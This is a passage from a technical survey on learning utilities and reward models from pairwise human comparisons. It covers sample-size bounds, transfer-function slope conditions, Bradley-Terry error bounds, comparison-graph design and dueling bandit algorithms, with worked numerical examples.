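With the logistic function, L = 1 and w = 0.1, the bias is at most 1/4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.025. Keeping the sampling error within 0.025 with 95% confidence takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.025²), or about 2,950 comparisons. If the sampled options win 60% of these comparisons, we can be 95% confident that every option in the region beats y between 55% and 65% of the time. The number of options in the region doesn't affect the confidence level, because every option's bound depends on a single random quantity, p̂.

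The bias bound is often pessimistic because it uses the curve's steepest slope. If a region wins about 90% of its comparisons, the logistic slope there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the bias is closer to 0.009 than to the bound of 0.025.

A learner usually wants estimates for many regions that all hold at once. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024), which presents a method for ranking solutions to mathematics problems by comparing them in pairs, gives the formula for N estimates, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ). A hundred regions then need about 6,600 comparisons each, and a million regions need only about 14,000 each, because the number per region grows with the logarithm of N.

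Sharma and colleagues use a much larger sample, 16 ln(T/δ)/w², where T is the total number of comparisons. In most of their experiments T is 100 million. With δ = 0.05 and w = 0.1, the formula gives about 34,000 comparisons per region for a sampling error of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,100 would be enough, even allowing for 100 million separate estimates. The constant 16 simplifies the proof and isn't a guide to how much data to collect.

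The number of regions accounts for most of the data required. Covering a unit square with regions of width 0.1 takes 100 regions (if distance means the larger of the two coordinate differences), and so about 660,000 comparisons in all. Halving the total error requires halving both the width and the sampling error. That quadruples both the number of regions and the number of comparisons in each, so it takes 16 times as much data. In d dimensions the factor is 2^(d+2), and in ten dimensions a width of 0.1 requires ten billion regions.

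The bias bound is the same for every opponent y, so it holds for an option's average win rate against random opponents, its Borda score, as well as for its win rate against a fixed reference. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) applies the Borda score to language models. Its method fits the score directly from the comparisons, and its proof assumes that the link function is Lipschitz to connect the score with the unobserved reward.

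### An option that the sample misses

Suppose the reference has utility 0 and every option in a region has utility −1, except for a single option x* with utility 3. People choose according to the logistic function, so Γ is still 1/4. The other options in the region beat the reference 27% of the time, and x* beats it 95% of the time. Uniform sampling from a continuous region misses x* with probability 1. As the comparisons accumulate, p̂ converges to 27%, which is the region's average but 68 percentage points too low for x*. No analysis of these data could correct the error, because the data would look the same if x* had utility −1.

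The argument fails here because u jumps, even though ρ is smooth. With L = 1 and a region of width 0.1, x* could be at most 0.1 better than its neighbours. Its utility would then be at most −0.9, so it would still lose to the reference at least 71% of the time.

A jump in ρ causes similar errors. If judges always pick the better option and a region's utilities are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, half of the region always beats a reference with utility 0 and half always loses to it. The estimated win probability for the region settles at 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points for every option that isn't exactly tied with the reference.

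Even when both conditions hold, small peaks can be hard to find. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, constructs its hardest problems with numerical payoffs of 0 or 1 and an expected payoff that is flat along an interval except for one bump of height ε. If L = 1, the bump is 2ε wide, since it has to rise and fall at a slope of at most 1. It could be in about 1/(2ε) different places, and distinguishing it from flat ground takes on the order of 1/ε² observations in each. The total is of order 1/ε³, so halving the height multiplies the number of observations by eight. Estimating regions one by one has the same growth rate in one dimension, 2^(1+2) = 8, so a more refined method could not improve on that rate in the worst case.

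This also explains why a learner can't safely estimate ΓL from the comparisons alone. A steep change between two sampled options gives a lower bound on ΓL, but a gentle change doesn't rule out a narrow peak between them. Sharma and colleagues warn that a search that assumes too small a Γ may discard the region containing the best option, whereas too large a value mainly wastes comparisons on poor regions.

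### From regions to reward functions

Dividing the options into regions is impractical for text, which has far more than ten dimensions. Reward models instead carry information from one comparison to another by scoring every response with the same parameters, so a comparison of two responses also affects the scores of responses that look nothing like them.

The learner chooses its reward function after seeing the data, so it may choose one that fits by luck. To rule this out, the average error on the sample must be close to the true average error for every function the learner could have chosen. The ln(2N/δ) formula already handles a finite list of N functions, if the error on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. For an infinite class, one can use a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within α of some function on the list at every option.

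Because the transfer function's slope is at most Γ, a cover of reward functions is useful for predicting choices. If two reward functions differ by at most α at each option, their utility gaps differ by at most 2α and their predicted probabilities by at most 2Γα. This step doesn't assume that nearby options have similar utilities.

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives the standard estimate of how long the list must be. If d parameters determine the function, and small changes in them cause proportionally small changes in its values, about (1/α)^d functions suffice, and the logarithm of that number grows only as d ln(1/α). For example, let the reward be a weighted sum of ten features, with weights between −1 and 1 and features whose absolute values add up to at most 1 for each option. With α = 0.025, a grid of 40 values for each weight provides a cover of 40¹⁰ functions,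 roughly ten quadrillion. Under the logistic function, replacing a reward function with the nearest one on the list changes the predicted probabilities by at most 0.0125 and the squared prediction errors by at most 0.025. About 32,500 comparisons are then enough to bring the sample and true averages of the squared error within 0.075 of each other for the whole class, with 95% confidence. A margin of 0.075 is still coarse, since always predicting 50% has a squared error of 0.25. But achieving it takes only eleven times as many comparisons as a single region did, whereas ten-dimensional cubes needed billions of separate samples.

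Statisticians often replace the cover by a quantity called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Following the definition in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings* (2016), attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, to each of n data points Xᵢ. The complexity of the class F is

R(F) = average over the signs of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(Xᵢ) for any f in F.

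A class that can match any pattern of signs has high complexity, and its good fit to real data proves little. *BaRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning large models cheaply, states the two inequalities that matter here. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true average loss ≤ sample average loss + 2R(loss ∘ F) + 3M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where M is the largest possible loss and loss ∘ F is the class of losses that the functions produce. The contraction inequality then bounds the complexity of the losses. If the loss changes by at most K for each unit change in the function's output, R(loss ∘ F) ≤ K·R(F).

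For a reward model, the output is the utility gap, and K is the steepest slope of the training loss as a function of that gap. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) applies the inequality to the usual logistic loss, for which K = 1. If the reward is linear in its features, with a weight vector of length at most W and feature differences of length at most 1, the complexity of the gaps with n comparisons is at most W/√n. With W = 5 and 10,000 comparisons, the complexity term is 0.10 and the last term is about 0.20, so the true loss exceeds the sample loss by at most 0.30. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With a million comparisons, the limit on the excess falls to 0.03. The bound does not include the number of features.

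The slope can also vary between comparisons. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) analyses a loss in which each comparison has its own margin m, the lead the preferred response should have. The slope is then at most 1/m, so a comparison with a margin of 2 contributes a slope of at most 1/2 to the bound, and one with a margin of 0.5 contributes at most 2.

These bounds relate the learned function's performance on new comparisons to its performance on the sample. They don't show that the class contains a good reward function. To address this, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that the true reward is Hölder smooth, a family of conditions that includes the Lipschitz one, so that a neural network can approximate it. The network size in its proof grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions unless the reward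 is correspondingly smoother. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that theories of pairwise comparison typically assume a smooth reward, and adds a condition on how often people's preferences are clear.

### Why the log-likelihood needs its own bound

Most methods fit utilities by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. If the chosen option's fitted utility minus the rejected option's is z, the loss for that comparison is −ln ρ(z), and its slope has absolute value ρ′(z)/ρ(z). A finite Γ bounds the numerator but not the ratio, because ρ(z) can be close to zero.

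With the logistic function, the ratio is 1 − ρ(z), which never exceeds 1. With the linear function, it is 1/(1 + z), which grows without limit as z approaches −1. At z = −1 the linear model gives the observed choice a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. A single mistaken comparison can therefore rule out a set of utilities that fits all the others.

| Gap of the chosen option | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
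|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 0.71 | 1.45 | 10 |
| −0.99 | 0.73 | 1.52 | 100 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.53 | infinite |

The entries are the slopes of the loss. In the probit column, the slope keeps growing beyond the range shown, reaching 5.2 at a gap of −5, so it is bounded only if the utilities are bounded.

Work on a related problem, one-bit matrix completion, makes this condition explicit. There, a learner estimates a table of hidden numbers from yes-or-no answers, such as whether a user liked a film. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) defines the "steepness" of the link function ρ as the largest value of ρ′/(ρ(1 − ρ)) over the permitted range, and treats its flatness separately. This ratio is the slope of the log-odds. The steepness is therefore 1 for the logistic function over any range, but the bound for the probit in *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint*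 (2015) grows in proportion to the range.

Shah and colleagues use a more cautious constant for pairwise comparisons. They divide the steepest slope of ρ by the value of ρ(1 − ρ) at the largest possible gap, although the two occur at different gaps. For logistic utilities with gaps up to 5, their constant is about 38, while the steepness is still 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* instead handles very small probabilities by assuming that people rarely compare options with very different rewards.

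One can keep the linear function by holding all gaps below a limit less than 1, such as 0.9, which caps the slope of the log loss at 10. Another remedy is to minimise the squared prediction error, (1 − ρ(z))², instead of the log loss. The slope of the squared error is at most 2Γ for every Lipschitz transfer function, and its value never exceeds 1, so no single choice can rule out an otherwise good fit.

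## How a lower slope bound lets utilities be recovered

An upper slope bound lets us predict choices from approximate utilities. When we infer utilities from choices alone, the lower slope bound λ determines how much we can learn from a sample.

### From probabilities back to utilities

Suppose the true utility gap between two options is z, and we know the preference probability to within ε. We look up the gap ẑ at which the transfer function takes our estimated value. If the slope of ρ is at least λ over the range that contains both gaps, then

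λ|ẑ − z| ≤ |ρ(ẑ) − ρ(z)| ≤ ε,

so the gap is wrong by at most ε/λ. In the other direction, an error of ε in the gap changes the probability by at most Γε.

The logistic function is flattest at the largest gap, B, so λ is its slope there, 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). For large B, this is close to e^(−B).

| Utility range B | Preference at a gap of B | λ | κ = Γ/λ | Largest gap error if the probability is off by 0.001 |
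|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 | 22 |

The guarantee in the last row is useless, because two gaps between −10 and 10 can't differ by more than 20. These are worst cases, though. Where two options are nearly equal, the slope is about 1/4, and the same error in the probability changes the gap by only 0.004.

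The slope ratio κ doesn't depend on the unit of utility, so we can use it to compare transfer functions. The probit function reaches a preference of 99.3% at a gap of 2.47, and its κ up to that gap is 21. For the logistic function, κ is 38 up to the gap that gives the same preference. Sharma and colleagues keep all gaps between −1 and 1, where κ is 1.3 for the logistic function, 1.6 for the probit and exactly 1 for the linear.

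The error from a finite sample is slightly smaller than the table suggests, because the observed share varies less when comparisons are lopsided. If x beats y with probability p, the observed share in n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the logistic slope, p(1 − p), gives a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)) for the estimated utility gap. Reducing this to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons when the options are equal, about 15,000 at a gap of 5 and about 2.2 million at a gap of 10.

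### Comparing two options through a third

The preference gap Δ(x, y) is the probability that x beats y, minus one half. Unlike utility gaps, preference gaps generally don't add up along a chain of options, but κ limits the discrepancy. Sharma and colleagues use two relaxed triangle inequalities for a third option v.

If v lies between the others, so that u(x) ≥ u(v) ≥ u(y), then

Δ(x, y) ≤ κ(Δ(x, v) + Δ(v, y)).

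To prove this, we use the fact that Δ(x, y) = ρ(u(x) − u(y)) − ρ(0) is at most Γ(u(x) − u(y)). The utility gap u(x) − u(y) is the sum of u(x) − u(v) and u(v) − u(y). By the lower slope bound, these parts are at most Δ(x, v)/λ and Δ(v, y)/λ. Adding these bounds and multiplying by Γ gives the result. For the logistic and probit functions, the inequality holds even without κ, because both curves become less steep as the gap grows.

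The factor is harder to avoid when v is worse than both. If u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(v), then

Δ(x, y) ≤ κ(Δ(x, v) − Δ(y, v)).

Here the difference in brackets equals ρ(u(x) − u(v)) − ρ(u(y) − u(v)), which is at least λ(u(x) − u(y)), while Δ(x, y) is still at most Γ(u(x) − u(y)).

For example, if x, y and v have utilities of 5, 4 and 0 and choices are logistic, x beats v 99.3% of the time and y beats v 98.2% of the time, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. In a direct comparison, x beats y 73% of the time, a preference gap of 23 points, which is about 20 times that difference. The inequality allows this ratio because κ is 38 at B = 5. A learner that judges options only by their results against a weak common opponent will therefore struggle to tell the good ones apart.

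### The curvature of the loss

Most methods fit all the utilities at once by maximum likelihood instead of inverting the probabilities one at a time. The precision of the estimates then depends on the curvature (the second derivative) of the log loss, −ln ρ(z). Sharper curvature around the minimum narrows the range of utilities that explain the data well. If the loss is almost flat there, very different utilities explain the data about equally well.

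For the logistic function, the first derivative of the loss is −(1 − ρ(z)), so the second derivative is ρ′(z), the slope of the transfer function. The smallest curvature over gaps up to B is therefore λ. For other transfer functions, the curvature and the slope differ, and Shah and colleagues directly assume that the curvature is at least some γ > 0 for every gap that can occur.

Suppose people compare one pair 1,000 times and we compute the loss at a utility gap that is off by 0.5. If the true gap is 0, the error raises the total expected loss by about 31, which is overwhelming evidence against the wrong value. If the true gap is 5, the error raises the loss by at most 1, which ordinary sampling variation can easily hide.

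The utilities have to be bounded. If an option has won all of its comparisons, raising its utility always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of every method grows without bound if the utilities can be arbitrarily large.

### An error bound for linear rewards

The best-known bound for reward learning comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward of a response x is θ*·φ(x), a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

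‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+ηI) ≤ C√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + ηW²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ* is the vector of true weights, and W is the greatest length that the true or fitted vector may have.
- n is the number of comparisons, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't evaluate.
- Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons, where xᵢ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i.
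- ‖v‖_M is √(vᵀMv) for a matrix M, and I is the identity matrix.
- η is any positive number. It can be zero if the feature differences cover every direction in which the weights can vary.
- γ is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B is the largest possible utility gap, equal to 2W times the greatest length of a feature vector.

So γ is the λ of the table above. (The lemma as printed has half this range in the exponents, but its proof derives the full range.) With η = 0 the bound becomes

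‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/λ)√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof bounds the error in the fitted weights by comparing sampling noise with the curvature of the loss. With unlimited data, the gradient of the loss would be zero at the true weights. In a finite sample, its size there is of order √(d/n). Moving a distance h from the true weights can therefore lower the loss by at most about h√(d/n), while the curvature raises it by at least γh². The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights, so their distance h from the true weights must satisfy γh² ≤ h√(d/n), up to a constant. This means h is at most about √(d/n)/γ.

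The factor 1/λ grows exponentially with the reward range. If B rises from 5 to 10, 1/λ grows from about 150 to 22,000, and keeping the bound unchanged requires about 21,000 times as many comparisons. The bound overstates how many comparisons are needed in large samples, because its proof treats every answer as if it were as noisy as possible, although near-certain answers hardly vary. Under the usual large-sample variance formula, which Zhu and colleagues also give, the squared error grows at most in proportion to 1/λ, not 1/λ². The same change in B would then require up to 146 times as many comparisons. This growth is still exponential, though some later methods avoid it.

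### Which pairs people compare

The square of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the average squared error of the fitted utility gaps over the pairs in the dataset. A small value guarantees good estimates for the pairs that people compared, but not for other pairs. For example, if the difference in accuracy equals the difference in length in every pair, the data determine only the sum of those two features' weights. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, μ, measures how much the feature differences vary in their least varied direction. The error in the weights is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ / √μ, so a small μ can be as damaging as a small λ.

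When every option has its own free utility, we can draw the comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two that people have compared. Unless a chain of lines connects every pair of options, the utilities have no common scale, whatever the slope of ρ. Shah and colleagues show that, among connected graphs, the shape strongly affects the error. They weight each line by the share of comparisons that it receives and form a matrix called the graph Laplacian, whose second-smallest eigenvalue plays the part of μ. It is the smallest possible value of

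(average of (e(x) − e(y))² over the comparisons) / (sum of e(x)² over the options),

where e is any list of errors that sum to zero. If μ is small, there is a pattern of errors that is large overall but almost invisible in the pairs that people compared. For m options, Shah and colleagues bound the expected total squared error by a constant times m/(μn), where the constant depends on ρ and the utility range.

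With m options, μ is at most 2/(m − 1), and dividing the comparisons equally among all pairs achieves this maximum. An example with 100 options of nearly equal utility, 100,000 comparisons and a logistic transfer function shows how much worse other designs are.

If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted gap between any two options has a standard error of about 0.06. If the options form a single line and people compare only neighbours, the standard error of the gap between the two ends is about 0.63, because errors accumulate over 99 links. In a "barbell", people compare all pairs within two groups of 50 but only one pair across the groups. That pair receives about 41 of the 100,000 comparisons, so the offset between the groups has a standard error of about 0.31, however well we know the utilities within each group.

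People don't need to compare every pair of options. If they instead compare each option with one central option, the total squared error is only about twice as large. For small samples, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph in which each option is compared with only a few others but no large group has only a few comparisons linking it to the rest.

They tested five designs on Mechanical Turk, using the circle, age and distance tasks described earlier, with 140 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to one design and fitted the Thurstone model to the answers of five workers at a time. The errors broadly agreed with the theory, even though people's choices needn't follow the Thurstone model exactly. Comparing all pairs worked best, and the line design worked worst.

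The choice of which options to compare also affects the slope at each comparison. Measuring a logistic gap of 10 to within a standard error of 0.1 took 2.2 million direct comparisons. With three intermediate options spaced 2.5 apart, about 23,000 comparisons of neighbours are enough, because each falls on a steeper part of the curve. A chain that is too long wastes comparisons, as the line of 100 options shows.

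### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. They define the connectivity of a dataset as the smallest value, over pairs of functions f and g in the class, of

(average squared difference between the gaps of f and g, over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses).

Connectivity is low when two reward functions can agree on almost every pair in the training data but disagree on the responses where developers will use the reward. Connectivity reduces to the Laplacian eigenvalue when each option has its own free utility, and to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features when rewards are linear.

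Writing μ for connectivity again, their bound on the average squared gap error over test pairs is a constant times

(1/(μc))(R + M√(ln(2/δ)/n)),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the utility gaps, and c and M depend on the range of the rewards. This covers many more reward functions than Zhu and colleagues' bound, but it shrinks more slowly. For linear rewards R is of order 1/√n, so halving the typical gap error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times under the linear bound.

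A fitted reward can still rank two responses correctly when its gap is wrong, provided the error is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. For any threshold k, the share of correctly ordered test pairs is therefore at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (average squared gap error)/k².

If 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.04, at least 86% of all pairs are in the right order.

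Synthetic experiments with 16 items support both parts of this account. One experiment kept the order of the true scores but spaced them evenly, which made the smallest margins larger. Accuracy improved, mainly in small samples and on the pairs that had been closest. Another experiment varied how often the losing responses had high or low scores. Extreme choices reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing the data to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

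They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using features from a Llama 3.1 language model. They tested all four models on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, after a separate reward model had relabelled those pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
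| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and have low connectivity to the test pairs. That fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to confirm it. The training labels also come from different sources, so some of the gap in accuracy may reflect disagreement about what makes a good answer. PKU-SafeRLHF does about as well as HH-RLHF, even though it has roughly a quarter of the connectivity.

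### Predicting winners and recovering weights

Predicting which of two options is better can be much easier than recovering the utilities. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies the two goals separately. In the paper, utility is a weighted sum of m features, each between 0 and 1, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The prediction error is the chance of naming the worse option in a new pair from the same source as the training pairs. The estimation error is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights.

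Suppose first that people always choose the better option. The learner then needs on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε comparisons to keep the prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ. But recovering the weights may be impossible. If one flat in each pair is both larger and cheaper, everyone chooses it, whatever importance they give to size and price. The learner can then predict every choice, but the comparisons provide no information about the weights.

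A perfectly consistent chooser has a transfer function that jumps at zero and is flat on both sides, so λ = 0, and the answers show which option is better but not by how much. If choices are noisy and the noise has a known distribution, the size of the utility gap can be estimated from how often each option wins. Suppose the features are size and cheapness, choices are logistic, and an apartment that is 0.4 larger and 0.2 cheaper wins 58% of the time. The utility gap is then 0.32, and since the weights sum to 1, they must be 0.6 for size and 0.4 for cheapness. An error of one percentage point in the 58% would move these weights by about 0.2. Pairs in which one apartment is larger and the other is cheaper would determine them more precisely. Ge and colleagues extend Zhu and colleagues' result to other transfer functions whose loss has enough curvature. Gaps never exceed 1 in their setting,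 so the exponential factor hardly matters.

Noise makes prediction harder, however, because nearly equal options become hard to order. With a logistic gap of 0.01, the better option wins 50.25% of the time, and identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 comparisons. Ge and colleagues show that, if the noise is continuous around zero, no method can predict winners efficiently for every distribution of pairs. They also show that efficient prediction is possible when the features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare. The negative result counts every mistake equally, even though choosing the worse of two options that differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01 in utility.

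So far the learner has used whatever pairs it was given, which Ge and colleagues call passive learning. An active learner chooses which pairs to ask about. With two features and no noise, it can first ask whether someone prefers more of one feature or the same amount more of the other. The answer shows which weight is above one half. Each further question, with the amounts adjusted, halves the remaining interval, so ten answers determine the weight to within about 0.001. For m features, Ge and colleagues' method needs on the order of m ln(√m/ε) questions to estimate the weights to within a distance ε, whereas passive learning could fail even with unlimited data.

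When the answers are noisy, their algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. This requires many answers because the halving strategy leads to questions about nearly tied options. For ten features, a logistic transfer function, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the repetitions used in the proof add up to roughly 18 million answers. By the usual large-sample formula, maximum likelihood would achieve the same accuracy with about 45,000 random pairs if the features are independent and evenly spread. The guarantee is probably loose, but much of the difference arises because a majority vote discards the size of the preference, which a known transfer function would convert into a utility gap.

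The main benefit of choosing questions is therefore better coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover least. Ge and colleagues argue that developers of language models already work somewhat like active learners, since they select pairs before collecting preferences. But developers who fix the whole list in advance can't adapt each question to the last answer. The halving algorithm also has to construct options with prescribed features, which is much harder for written responses than for flats described by size and price.

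## Searching for the best option by comparing pairs

Often the goal is only to find the best option, which doesn't require recovering every other option's utility. Yue and Joachims introduced the dueling bandit problem, in which the learner has this goal and is also penalized for showing people bad options during the search.

### How regret counts the cost

If the learner compares x_t with y_t in round t, and x* is the best option, the regret over T rounds is a sum of preference gaps:

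R(T) = Σ (Δ(x*, x_t) + Δ(x*, y_t)).

If the best option would beat the two options on show 60% and 70% of the time, that round adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. The learner may pick the same option twice, and comparing x* with itself adds no regret, but it also gives no information because the result is a coin toss. The learner must therefore incur some regret to learn, and a good method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. If total regret grows as T^(3/4), the average after 100 million rounds is 0.01 times some constant, and if it grows as √T, the average is 0.0001 times a constant.

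Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, calls this strong regret. Weak regret counts only the better of the two options, which makes sense when including a bad option alongside a good one does no harm, as when a shopper sees two products and buys the better one. Most of the literature uses strong regret.

Regret adds up preference gaps, so even a terrible option adds at most 0.5 to it. By the slope bounds, if an option's utility is s below the best, its preference gap is between λs and Γs.

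### Climbing by comparing neighbours

Yue and Joachims's algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps one current option w, which is a list of d adjustable numbers. Each round it does the following:

1. Pick a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compare w with the nearby option w + δv.
3. If the nearby option wins, move w a distance γ in the direction v. Otherwise leave w where it is.

If a step would leave the permitted set, the algorithm uses the nearest permitted option instead.

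The case of one adjustable number shows why the algorithm moves toward higher utility on average. Suppose the option to the right beats w with probability 1/2 + a, and the option to the left beats it with probability 1/2 − a. The algorithm tries each side half the time, so its average movement is γ(1/2 + a)/2 to the right minus γ(1/2 − a)/2 to the left, which is γa. The advantage a is roughly the slope of ρ at zero, times the slope of the utility, times δ. With logistic choices, a utility slope of 1 and δ = 0.2, a is about 0.05, so most individual moves are noise, but the average move is still toward higher utility.

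A longer probing distance δ makes a larger and the drift stronger. It also blurs the picture, because the algorithm is then climbing an average of the landscape over a wider neighbourhood. For large T, the proof bounds regret by approximately

2rd√T/δ + 13δΓL·T,

where r is the radius of a ball containing all the options and L is the Lipschitz constant of the utility. The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. The best compromise has δ proportional to T^(−1/4), and the total is then 2√(26rdΓL)·T^(3/4).

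The proof requires the options to form a convex set and the utility to be strictly concave, so that the only local maximum is the best option. The transfer function must be Lipschitz, convex below zero and concave above it, and its slope must change at a bounded rate. These conditions don't include a lower bound on the slope, but they imply one for the small utility gaps between neighbouring options. The curve is steepest at zero, and because its slope can't change abruptly, it is still steep at small gaps. It may be almost flat at large gaps, but the algorithm never has to measure those.

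Yue and Joachims tested the algorithm on five artificial utility functions over a 50-dimensional ball, with logistic choices. A random option has a regret of about 1 per round, which is the maximum. With the best probing distance for each function, the average regret ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 and was highest for the three utilities with large linear parts. Changing the probing distance by a factor of five raised the average regret by at most about 65%. Another algorithm, which received the exact win probability each round instead of only the winner, did about as well, and slightly worse on some functions. This suggests that the random directions added more noise than the one-bit answers.

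They also simulated a search engine with data from Microsoft. Each ranking method scored documents by a weighted sum of 367 features, and simulated users compared two rankings of about 50 documents. Utility was ten times NDCG@10, a standard measure that gives the best possible top ten a score of 1. After ten million comparisons, the algorithm reached an NDCG@10 between 0.589 and 0.596, depending on how many queries it compared before each move. A ranking support vector machine, a standard method trained on relevance labels for individual documents, reached 0.612. With that difference, a simulated user would prefer the support vector machine's ranking only about 54% of the time, so the search came close with much less information.

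The theorem does not cover this result, because NDCG jumps when two documents swap places, so the utility was not continuous, and it had several local peaks. Even if the theorem applied, its bound would be uninformative at this scale. With r = 1, d = 367 and ΓL = 1, the bound doesn't drop below the largest possible regret until about 1.5 billion comparisons.

### Faster search under stronger assumptions

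In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and sees a numerical payoff. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) shows how to reuse algorithms for that problem when the transfer function is linear.

Their method for large sets of options, Doubler, divides time into epochs of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. In each round an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses one of the two options and receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The opponent is a random draw from the options that the bandit algorithm chose in the previous epoch. If ū is the average utility of those opponents, option y has an average payoff of

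(1 + u(y) − ū)/2.

Within an epoch ū is constant, so the payoff is half the utility plus a constant, which is the kind of problem the bandit algorithm was designed to solve. Its choices in one epoch become the opponents in the next, so as its choices get better, both sides of the comparison improve.

This holds only because ρ has a constant slope. With a logistic curve, the average payoff would still rise with u(y), but the size of the increase would depend on the opponents. If the utility were a weighted sum of features, for example, the payoff would not be, so an algorithm that relies on linearity would fit the wrong function.

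Doubler's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear utilities over a compact convex set, and as (ln T)² for a finite list of options. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, reduced the finite-case rate to ln T by using a single opponent in each epoch, the option identified as best in the previous epoch. Ailon and colleagues also proposed Sparring, in which two bandit algorithms play against each other. Sparring did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a regret bound because each algorithm's payoffs keep changing as the other learns.

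*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) allows ρ to be curved but assumes more about the utility. The utility must be strongly concave (it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and smooth (its slope changes at a bounded rate). Regret then grows as √(T log T). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 43,000 at 100 million rounds, compared with a million for T^(3/4). Kumagai also proves that no method can improve on this growth rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

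The algorithm still compares the current option with a random neighbour. It probes shorter distances in directions where the boundary is close, and it shortens its probes over the rounds. Because of smoothness, probing at distance δ now introduces an error of order δ² in the objective, whereas the general Lipschitz argument allowed for order δ.

Unlike Yue and Joachims, Kumagai needs a positive λ over the whole utility range, even though the algorithm compares only neighbours. This is because the proof tracks the probability that the best option would beat the current one, and those two may be far apart. If the utility has curvature α, the win probability's curvature along the line between them is guaranteed only to be at least λα/2. When this low curvature is the main difficulty, the stated bound grows as 1/√λ, so a transfer function 100 times flatter at its flattest point raises the bound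 about tenfold.

### Transfer functions that are flat at zero

As the search approaches the best option, nearly all its comparisons are between almost equal options, so the slope of ρ at zero matters most. The logistic and probit curves are steepest there. But people may barely notice small differences and react strongly to larger ones, in which case the curve is flat at zero and steepens on either side.

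Saha, Koren and Mansour study this case in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022, published at ICML 2025). They record each comparison as +1 or −1, so their transfer function gives an average outcome s between −1 and 1. The probability of winning is (1 + s)/2, which makes s twice the preference gap. For instance, an average outcome of 0.2 is a win rate of 60%. They require that, for some p ≥ 1 and c > 0, the slope of s is at least c·p·|z|^(p−1) when the utility gap z is near zero. The size of the preference gap is therefore at least (c/2)|z|^p for small z.

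The three standard curves have p = 1. With a larger p, the slope at zero can vanish, so λ = 0 on any range that includes zero. The table shows the effect for ρ(z) = 1/2 + z^p/2 at positive gaps, with the matching curve at negative gaps.

| p | Win rate at a gap of 0.1 | Comparisons to pick the better option with 95% confidence | Extra comparisons to halve the error, smooth utility | The same, strongly concave utility |
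|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 270 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 50.5% | 27,000 | 256 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 50.05% | 2.7 million | 4,096 times | 64 times |

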